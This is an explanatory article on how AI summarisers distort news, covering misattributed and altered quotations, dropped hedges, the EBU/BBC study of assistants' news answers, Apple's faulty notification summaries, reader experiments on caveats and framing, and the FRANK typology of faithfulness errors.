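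Summarising should be easier than either of these tasks, because the source often contains the necessary caution. In the coffee item, Dr Lee has already raised diet as an alternative explanation, so the model does not have to think of it. But a warning in the source does not guarantee a careful summary. Some of the abstracts in Carro and colleagues' headline test stated that correlation does not imply causation. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote as a journalist, 85.7% of its headlines for these abstracts were correlational, hardly more than the 84.1% for abstracts with no cue either way. GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts with the warning than for abstracts with causal wording.

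## How summaries lose or change who said something

Faulty summary (c) of the coffee item attributes the National Coffee Board's claim to Dr Lee. Many claims in the news matter mainly because of who made them, such as a government's reason for a tariff or an industry body's view of its own product. A newspaper that reports such a claim vouches only that somebody made it. "The National Coffee Board said coffee was protective" can be true even if coffee does nothing for gout, so it does not entail "coffee is protective".

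### Five kinds of error

The table shows five ways to get an attribution wrong, using invented summaries of the coffee item. For the last one, we assume that a newspaper called the *Herald* published the item.

| Error | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| The attribution disappears | Coffee is protective. |
| The claim goes to the wrong speaker | Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee. |
| The quotation changes | "Diet explains it," said Dr Lee. |
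| Several speakers become one | Experts say coffee drinkers get less gout because coffee is protective. |
| The publisher gets the credit | Coffee is protective, according to the *Herald*. |

Real cases of all five appear in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC-led study of AI assistants' answers to news questions, and in its accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*.

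When Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, taken from an interview. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as its own, although several economists had refuted it. Sometimes an answer omits the genre of the source as well as the speaker. Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility, but did not mention that this came from a satirical column.

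Dropping an attribution is a serious error when people dispute the claim or the speaker has an interest in it. If a summary shortens "The company hid its losses, a former employee said" to "The company hid its losses", it presents an allegation as fact. Reporters also attribute plain facts, and there the omission matters less. "A man died in the fire, police said" loses little if a summary leaves out "police said".

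The second error can occur even when the source is clear. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, had called the deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker. A summary can also quote the right person but describe them misleadingly. In an answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" who was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

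The words inside quotation marks must be the speaker's own, so the rewording that defines abstractive summarisation is an error there. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the answer quoted the head of the Unite union as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's version would be passable as a paraphrase. The same answer contained two more quotations, from the union and the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

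A summariser can misquote someone by moving a single quotation mark. Several news outlets had reported that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought that the outlets' wording had probably led to the mistake. Other misquotations change the meaning. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the quotation to say that the criteria "remain unmet", which made a statement of principle into a judgement on Turkey, and it left out the Parliament's name.

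Newspapers can also misattribute words if they trust a summary. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that the *New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

Merging speakers is harder to spot, because every part of the sentence may have a real source. The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Perplexity why Ukraine can't join NATO. The answer included the claims that a country at war cannot join and that possible membership was a reason for Russia's invasion, but it did not make clear that these were the positions of opposing sides. Summaries can also merge publishers. Perplexity credited reports on an earthquake in Myanmar to RTBF, the French-language Belgian broadcaster, when they came almost entirely from news agencies and carried a joint byline.

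The fifth error attributes a claim to a publisher that only reported it, or never reported it at all. Gemini wrote of "critics, including SVT" who argued that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT had not criticised him. Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", ZDF's news service, with the view that climate change had made forest fires around Los Angeles more likely, when the view belonged to Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The website of Georgia's public broadcaster had nothing on whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, but Perplexity treated this as a denial and wrote that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

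The toolkit classifies these errors differently. It has four categories for quotations (invented, altered, credited to the wrong speaker, and not marked as quotations) and two for opinions (not presented as an opinion, and credited to the wrong person or organisation). Merged speakers and false credits to publishers fall under its categories for context, opinion and sourcing. One mistake can belong to several categories, so the rates for quotation and opinion problems should not be added together. The EBU, for example, lists ChatGPT's error about the minerals deal under both.

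### Why attributions are easy to lose

Many attributions, such as "police said" or "she added", are only two or three words long, and the training loss gives them no extra weight. Longer attributions are a problem because cutting them saves a lot of space. For example, "The National Coffee Board said" makes up five of the eight words in its sentence.

Attributions are also easier to lose at the end of a sentence, where news writers often put them, as in "Coffee drinkers get less gout, a study suggests". A model that has written "gout" already has a complete sentence. If it then gives a full stop a higher probability than a comma, it drops the attribution and the sentence still reads well. An attribution at the start is safer in this respect, because a model that has written "A study suggests that" has to add the claim to complete the sentence.

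The speaker's name is often in a different part of the article from the quotation, because reporters tend to give a name and title once and then use "she" or "the minister". Suppose an article opens with a president's visit to a factory, introduces his economy minister in the third paragraph, and quotes her in the sixth with "she said". To attribute the quotation correctly, a model has to connect the sixth paragraph with the third. If it fails, it is most likely to name the president instead, because the article is mostly about him. ChatGPT's error about the minerals deal fits this pattern, but the evaluators did not trace the causes of the errors they recorded.

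Copying whole sentences doesn't solve this problem. An extractive summary might include "'The deal is fair,' she said" but omit the earlier sentence that introduces the speaker, a minister. If the preceding sentence in the summary is about another woman, readers will probably attribute the quote to that woman, even though every word comes from the article.

An article may name an expert only once, but the publisher's name also appears in the web address and often in the user's request. That could explain why summaries so easily change "a researcher told ZDF" to "according to ZDF".

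### What the BBC and the EBU measured

The EBU's study gives rates for some of these errors. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Before each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. They also lifted the blocks that many of them use to keep assistants off their websites.

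Journalists from the broadcasters then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising (adding a judgement that readers might take for the broadcaster's). For each criterion, they reported no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

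Of the 2,709 rated answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of any size. Significant problems were most common with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The table gives the results by assistant. Its two quotation columns cover only the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation. The second uses the EBU's raw counts and includes minor problems.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Quotations, significant | Quotations, any problem | Opinion and fact |
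|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 35% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 56% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 36% | 6% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 12% | 40% | 6% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, the share of answers with a significant problem would be about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing problem about 18%. The sourcing category also covers more than false attribution. The EBU counted every answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing problem, whether or not its claims were true, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link.

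Another common problem in Gemini's answers is closer to the fifth error. In 54% of them, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, typically a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to a different publisher or no link at all. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that the request to use a broadcaster's material may have prompted Gemini to mention the broadcaster without using its articles. People who ask about the news without naming a publisher might therefore see this less often.

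The 12% for quotations combines wrong words and wrong speakers, which the EBU does not report separately. It is also a rate per answer, so an answer with five quotations counts as faulty if one of them is wrong, and the share of faulty quotations is probably lower. Copilot had the fewest faulty answers but also quoted least, in 28% of its answers compared with 46% for Perplexity.

Separating opinion from fact was a significant problem in only 6% of answers, but at least a minor one in 24%. Editorialising was a significant problem in 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to a broadcaster's content. For example, ChatGPT called Trump's way of setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited RTBF, which had used neither word.

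Problems were more common on contested or fast-moving subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. To answer the Orbán question, an assistant has to keep track of who holds which opinion.

The EBU gives no rate for over-confidence, but many evaluators complained about it. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. A BBC evaluator objected that Gemini tried to fill a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". An assistant can also be over-confident by stating an opinion without attributing it to anyone. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", a judgement that a news article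 would normally attribute to an analyst.

Answers about the Myanmar earthquake show that a summary can name its source and still distort what the source said. According to RTVE, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini wrote that the Survey had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". This kept the attribution and a hedge but left out the probability, so a reader would not learn that the Survey thought a toll in that range less likely than not. Perplexity gave the range but added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which makes the forecast sound like a count awaiting confirmation.

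### Changes since the first BBC study

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of change over time:

| Significant problems, BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity improved on accuracy. Differences between the rounds could also bias the comparison in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of at least three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which could hide some improvement. The organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing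 stories, which assistants find difficult. This could make the improvement look larger than it was.

No later round of the study seems to have appeared. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), said the organisation was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figures from October 2025. Those figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025, and the companies have replaced their models several times since.

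### Searching, summarising and the choice of raters

The assistants searched the web, chose sources and then wrote an answer, rather than summarising an article they were given, so the EBU's rates mix retrieval errors with summarising errors. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. Its mistake was choosing such an old article, which it may have summarised faithfully. ChatGPT's error about the minerals deal was a summarising error, because the article it cited had the right name.

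The closest figure to a rate of unfaithful summarising is 15%, the share of answers referring to a broadcaster's content that misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation. This is only a rough guide, because some answers named a broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. Of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, 87 had such a problem where they cited the evaluating broadcaster's own content. In those cases, the journalists could compare the quotation with an article from their own newsroom.

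That is one advantage of having publishers rate answers about their own work, but publishers also have a stake in the results. The EBU wants them to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and it presented the results alongside demands on developers and regulators. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 teams, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Journalists may also care more than other readers about whether an answer credits an opinion to their employer or to a guest on one of its programmes.

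The organisers hid the assistants' names, which prevented the raters from favouring one company but not from being strict with all of them. Teams at each broadcaster also checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem the raters reported. This should have removed some false alarms, but it couldn't find problems that the raters had missed.

The results still differed widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with any significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%. Among answers with quotations, the share with significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25%. Some of this variation may be because assistants are worse in some languages, or because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions. The EBU accepts that differences in how strictly people applied the scale probably contributed too. It is hard to tell how much, because the EBU does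 not report how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating.

### Apple's news notifications

Apple's notification summaries are a simpler case because they involve no web search. The feature, part of Apple's set of AI tools for its devices, Apple Intelligence, condenses several notifications from an app into one. In December 2024, the week it launched in the UK, an alert under the BBC's name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. BBC News reported in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* that the rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

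Other publishers had similar problems. In November, an alert for three *New York Times* articles included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the article reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. BBC News could not independently verify the screenshot of the alert. The mistake resembles a dropped hedge, because it presents a possible arrest as one that has happened.

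A summary for users of the BBC Sport app read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay", according to ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about another player. The model presumably took the nationality from the story and added a more famous name, which would be another case of stored knowledge overriding the source.

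All three alerts misreported events and also contained the fifth attribution error. They seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps, so a reader had good reason to believe that the BBC had reported a shooting.

These cases do not show how often the feature failed, because people shared the mistakes and not the correct summaries, and Apple had not disclosed how many problems users had reported. The cases are also a poor guide to larger models. Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that he understood Apple to be using its own model with 3 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone. A notification may also contain little more than a headline, which gives a model little context for correcting a misreading.

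Apple declined to comment on the BBC's complaint in December. In January 2025 it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer, which critics considered inadequate. After the feature also produced a faulty summary of *Washington Post* content, Apple switched it off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, as BBC News reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, which no summariser could guarantee.

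The news summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could turn summaries on or off for each category of app, and that news summaries appeared in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence as their author. Apple also said it had improved the summaries. A red warning on the setup screen, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, read: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The feature then remained in iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*.

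The label deals with the fifth error, since readers can now see that the words are Apple's and not the publisher's. It does not make the summaries more accurate, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported strange news summaries from the test version. Even with the warning, readers would have to open each article to find out whether its summary is right.

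## What changed wording does to readers

Experiments suggest that some changes of wording greatly affect what readers believe, while others that researchers count as faithfulness errors go largely unnoticed.

### Causal wording

Adams and colleagues (2017) studied how readers rank the causal and correlational phrases in news headlines. The seven-step scale that Sumner and colleagues devised for press releases distinguishes three kinds of cautious statement: correlational ("Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates"), ambiguous ("linked to cancer risk") and conditionally causal ("might increase cancer risk"). According to a replication of Sumner and colleagues' study, readers did not consistently distinguish between these three. They did separate them from firmer wording such as "increases cancer risk". In a later trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, researchers therefore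 sorted headlines into only two groups, strongly causal and cautious.

Some steps on the claim strength scale therefore matter more to readers than others. If a source reports that coffee drinkers get less gout and a summary turns this into "coffee may prevent gout", the claim rises from step 1 to step 2, but many readers will understand the two sentences in much the same way. Without "may", the claim reaches step 3, and readers notice that difference.

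Readers could be treating "associated with" and "might increase" alike because they read both as cautious, or because they read both as causal. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found evidence of causal readings in three studies. When participants read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y, they inferred that X causes Y. When they read only that X "is associated with" Y, they inferred that Y causes X. So readers can draw a causal conclusion from a summary that contains no causal word. However, participants read these statements on their own, whereas a news article often has room to warn against the inference, as Dr Lee does in the coffee item.

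### Caveats

The best evidence on such warnings comes from Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. They showed people in online experiments short science stories, adapted from press releases, with and without a closing caveat. A general caveat said that more research was needed. A specific one added a reason, for instance that the task in the study had been too simple to capture everything the researchers were interested in. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100, and each group answered only one question:

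| Material | Question | Readers | Change with a caveat, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | How confident are the researchers? | 83 | −14 (general), −19 (specific) |
| Short stories | How cautious are the researchers? | 99 | +13 (general), +17 (specific) |
| Short stories | How interesting is the story? | 81 | 0 for both |
| Short stories | How easy is it to understand? | 99 | −2 for both, not significant |
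| Short stories, nonsense caveat | How confident are the researchers? | 99 | −6 |
| Short stories, nonsense caveat | How interesting is the story? | 99 | −2, not significant |
| Full press releases | How confident are the researchers? | 98 | About −5 |
| Full press releases | How interesting is the story? | 100 | 0 |

The effects on confidence in the first row are large, at 0.90 and 1.18 standard deviations. Caveats seem to have had little or no effect on interest. In the first experiment, the data were more than eight times as likely if caveats made no difference to interest as if they did. In the experiment with full press releases, the choice of topic changed interest by 10 points and the caveat changed it by 0.2, so the interest question was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

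The "nonsense" caveats began with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" but went on to describe a further result that limited nothing. Readers still thought the researchers were less confident, though the effect was much weaker than that of a caveat they could understand. The same material had no such effect after an opening such as "In an exciting development", so readers were reacting partly to the opening phrase. A summary with no room to explain limitations could therefore keep some of the caution in its source with a short phrase like "the researchers warn of limitations".

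These experiments are directly relevant to summaries because leaving out a caveat reverses the comparison. They probably overstate the effect on news readers, for two reasons. First, the caveat in the short stories was the last thing people read before they answered, and the effect shrank to 0.36 standard deviations with full press releases. Second, Bott and colleagues asked how confident the researchers were. A reader can notice that scientists are being careful and still decide to drink more coffee, and the experiments didn't ask participants what they themselves believed about the finding.

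Many news articles have no caveat for a summariser to drop. Among British press releases from 2011 that made causal statements about correlational research, 14% contained a suitable caveat, as did 18% of the resulting news stories. Writers may leave caveats out for fear of boring people, but the press releases give little support for that fear. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 63% of the releases with a caveat about cause led to news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. This is only a correlation. For caveats about health advice, releases with a caveat led to coverage less often than those without (48% against 56%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

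Bott and colleagues tested editors' likely reactions more directly by asking 29 journalism students to pick newsworthy press releases in a mock newsroom. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices, though the students sometimes cited the need for further research as a reason for rejecting a release. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on readers because the sample was small and consisted of students rather than working editors.

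### Confident wording

In the mock newsroom, half of the press releases had a strong headline such as "Extra testosterone reduces empathy", and half had a weaker one with "may reduce" or "linked to". The wording did not affect which releases the students picked either, so dropping "may" probably does little to make a headline more attractive. The students did not rate how much they believed the headlines.

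A text's style can also give readers an impression of confidence. In the experiment with full press releases, Bott and colleagues chose two stories with simple, clear messages on appealing topics and two with more complex findings. Readers rated the researchers behind the simple stories about 6 points more confident, the same difference that removing a caveat made. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of simplicity from that of topic. But if simplicity is responsible, a clear summary could make a finding sound more certain even if it keeps every hedge.

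Dropping a hedge probably affects readers' beliefs more when it clearly changes how certain a claim sounds. Belem and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which version of a finding sounded more certain. If people who are looking for a difference can't agree on it, it is unlikely to have much influence on someone skimming the news.

When a summary drops the limits on a finding, it may mislead general readers more than experts, because laypeople interpret generic claims more broadly than most scientists do. A scientist who reads "coffee lowers the risk of gout" may infer the missing limits from experience, while a general reader is more likely to apply the claim to everyone who drinks coffee.

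This evidence is indirect because none of these researchers ran the obvious experiment. It would show one group an AI summary of a news article with its hedge, show another group the same summary without it, and ask both how likely they think the claim is to be true.

### Framing in AI summaries

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested readers of AI summaries, using product reviews rather than news. They first measured how often a summary changes a text's framing, meaning whether it is positive, neutral or negative overall. Six models summarised 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the framing of each source and summary, and a different label counted as a change.

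Their headline figure is 26.42%. It averages over both kinds of text, and the rates for single models, which come from an earlier version of the paper and from Alessa and colleagues' reply to its reviewers, show that framing changed more often in the news interviews:

| Model | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
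| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Average | 30.5% | 22.4% |

A changed label often reflects only a small change in framing. For the first four models, nearly all the changes in the interviews were between neutral and either positive or negative, and less than 1% of summaries reversed the framing outright. Labelling errors must also account for some of the changes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings of 92% of reviews in a test. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of review-summary pairs would seem to change framing even if every summary were perfect, which is about the rate for the three best models on reviews. The real figure for labelling errors is probably lower, because GPT-4o-mini would tend to make the same mistake on a review and its summary.

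A different label also doesn't prove that a summary is unfaithful. One reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, and that the method forces them into a single category. The paper's own example has this problem. A customer liked several things about a tablet, listed its faults and said they were returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentioned all of this. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, though negative is arguably the better label for both.

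For the reader experiment, the researchers picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions and had 70 people read either the original reviews or AI summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read positive summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%.

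That is a big effect from a small experiment, and it concerns what people said they would do with no money at stake. A likely explanation is that a long favourable review contains complaints and reservations that a short summary leaves out. If so, dropping a caveat from news could have a similar effect, and a summary without Dr Lee's remark about diet could make readers keener on coffee. But people read reviews to decide whether to buy something, and they read most news without having a decision to make, so there is no good reason to expect a shift of 31 points from a news summary.

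### Summaries and memory

A summary can also affect how people remember an event they saw themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them either an accurate or a misleading written summary. Those who read the misleading version were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

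In the experiment described in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animation in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read the summary and took a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. The final sample was 328 people. When the summary gave the right sign, 83.6% of its readers chose that sign in the test. When it gave the wrong one, 44.8% chose the right sign, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly everyone (96.6%) still knew whether the video had shown day or night.

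The design adapts a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, who also swapped stop and yield signs. Loftus and Palmer had shown in 1974 that a single verb could have a similar effect. People asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other gave higher speed estimates than those who heard "hit". A week later, more of the "smashed" group remembered broken glass that had not been in the film.

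Several features of the new experiment probably made the gap larger. In the 1978 study, misleading information reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test than just after the event, and here the summary came just before the test. The accurate summary may also have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, so 83.6% is not a measure of unaided memory. Some of those who gave the wrong answer may have trusted the summary because they couldn't remember the sign, which is reasonable and doesn't require a false memory.

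Sim and colleagues introduced the errors themselves by editing AI-written summaries to swap the sign, so the experiment measures the effect of an error, not how often models make one. They tested the frequency separately by asking ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise the videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That rate does not apply to article summaries, because describing a video is a different task.

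According to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, telling participants that AI had written the summary made no difference to the effect, and neither did their trust in AI. This suggests that labels like the one Apple added to its news summaries may not help.

Most people who read a news summary did not witness the event, so they have no memory of it to distort. They also have nothing to check the summary against, which could make them more likely to accept an error. The swapped sign is most like an attribution error, in which one plausible name replaces another. It is less like a dropped "may", which changes only how sure the reader should be that the event happened.

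In the experiment closest to news, Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and his colleagues gave people misleading AI summaries of material they had read, or had them discuss it with a misleading chatbot. These participants retained less of the true information from their reading and were less confident about the true information they did recall, Deccan Herald reports.

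## How people annotate faithfulness errors

Researchers measure faithfulness errors by having people compare summaries with their sources. The error rates depend on what these annotators mark, how researchers combine their answers, and which errors the instructions describe. The instructions often don't clearly cover dropped hedges.

### What annotators mark

Annotators see an article next to its summary and judge spans (single words and phrases), sentences, or the whole summary. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark spans. For SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, three experts and five crowd workers scored each whole summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with its article. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues re-examined this collection in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026). In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), Pagnoni, Balachandran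 and Tsvetkov piloted ratings of whole summaries but switched to sentences because annotators agreed less when rating whole summaries.

The error rate depends on the unit annotators judge, such as a sentence or a whole summary. If 90% of sentences are faithful and the errors occur at random, 73% of three-sentence summaries are free of errors.

Pagnoni and colleagues' FRANK dataset covers 2,250 summaries of 500 articles, half from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence was factual, which here means consistent with the article, and if it wasn't, they chose one or more error types. Workers had to score at least 85% on a test to take part. After that, they regularly had to pick out a name that did not appear in the article and judge sentences the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

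The researchers corrupted these sentences by negating them, swapping a pronoun, scrambling the words or inserting a sentence from another article. They never removed a hedge, so a worker who overlooked every missing "may" could pass every check.

Researchers also need a rule for combining several people's answers. Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from the four models that Maynez and colleagues had tested, but they required only two of three workers to call a sentence faulty, while the earlier study required all three to agree. They found errors in 84% to 97% of summaries, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 79% in the earlier study. The two teams also used different annotators and samples, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

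### How researchers calculate agreement

Two annotators who call nearly every sentence faithful will agree most of the time even if neither reads the article. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p* − *p*꜀) / (1 − *p*꜀)

Here *p* is the share of items on which the annotators agree and *p*꜀ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators look for dropped hedges in 100 sentences, and each flags two, but never the same ones. They agree on 96 sentences. By chance they would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96.1%, so kappa is slightly below zero. When an error is rare, even 96% agreement can be no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement, and it can handle graded scales and missing answers.

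The kappa between FRANK's workers was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. Their majority verdict matched an expert's much more closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. The workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of only 0.39 even for sentences that all three considered faulty, so FRANK's overall error rates are more reliable than its breakdown by type.

When two of the three workers chose the same type of error, the one who disagreed often saw no error. This happened in 70% of the disagreements over pronouns and other references. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that workers who had read the article knew whom "he" meant and did not notice that the summary never named him. Similarly, an annotator who has just read that a finding is tentative might mentally supply a "may" that the summary left out.

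### The FRANK typology

FRANK has seven types of error. The first three in the table concern a single statement, the next two concern how statements fit together, and the last two cover statements that nobody can check against the article. The examples are invented.

| Type | What is wrong | Example based on the coffee item |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relationship | The National Coffee Board denied that coffee was protective. |
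| Entity | The people or things involved, or their attributes | The National Coffee Board said tea was protective. |
| Circumstance | A detail such as time, place or manner | Adults who drank three or more cups of coffee a week were less likely to develop gout. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing | It said coffee was protective. (The summary has not mentioned the Board.) |
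| Discourse link | The order of events or the logical connection between statements | Diet may explain the association, so the Board called coffee protective. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | Adults in Denmark who drank coffee were less likely to develop gout. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | Coffee adults the gout less a study. |

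The next table gives the share of summaries with at least one error, followed by how often each type occurred among the faulty summaries. A summary can have several types of error, so the percentages for the types in a row can add up to more than 100%. All the models date from before 2021.

| Model | Faulty | Relation | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Link | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
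| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | | | | |
| Seq2Seq | 74.8% | 11% | 46% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| PTGen | 26.5% | 4% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 6% | 56% | 6% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| BERTSum | 27.2% | 10% | 37% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 10% |
| BART | 23.8% | 4% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | | | | |
| PTGen | 96.9% | 16% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
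| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| TranS2S | 96.9% | 10% | 32% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| BertS2S | 83.7% | 10% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

(The paper's main text gives the totals for BERTSum and BART the other way round.)

Link errors, which include false causal links, appeared in only 3% of faulty summaries overall. *FRSUM* (2022) used *FRANK*'s typology but merged link, reference and grammar errors into "other" because they were so rare.

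### Sorting the coffee summaries

Summary (d) of the coffee item contains an out-of-article error because it mentions Denmark, which is not in the article. Summary (c), "Coffee is protective, said Dr Lee", contains an entity error because it names the wrong speaker.

Summary (b), "Drinking coffee cuts the risk of gout by 12%, a study suggests", is harder to classify. FRANK classes false causes as discourse link errors, which suits sentences like "The chief executive resigned because of job cuts", where "because" joins two events. In (b), the verb "cuts" expresses the cause, so a relation error fits better. FRANK's workers sometimes confused the two types, although they found too few link errors for a reliable comparison.

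The low rate of link errors therefore does not show that false causes were rare. The XSum models make almost no link errors, which Pagnoni and colleagues attribute to their one-sentence summaries, but a single sentence can easily contain a false "because". A simple remedy is to give causes their own category, as McKeown and her colleagues did in a 2024 study in which creative writers judged summaries of their own short stories.

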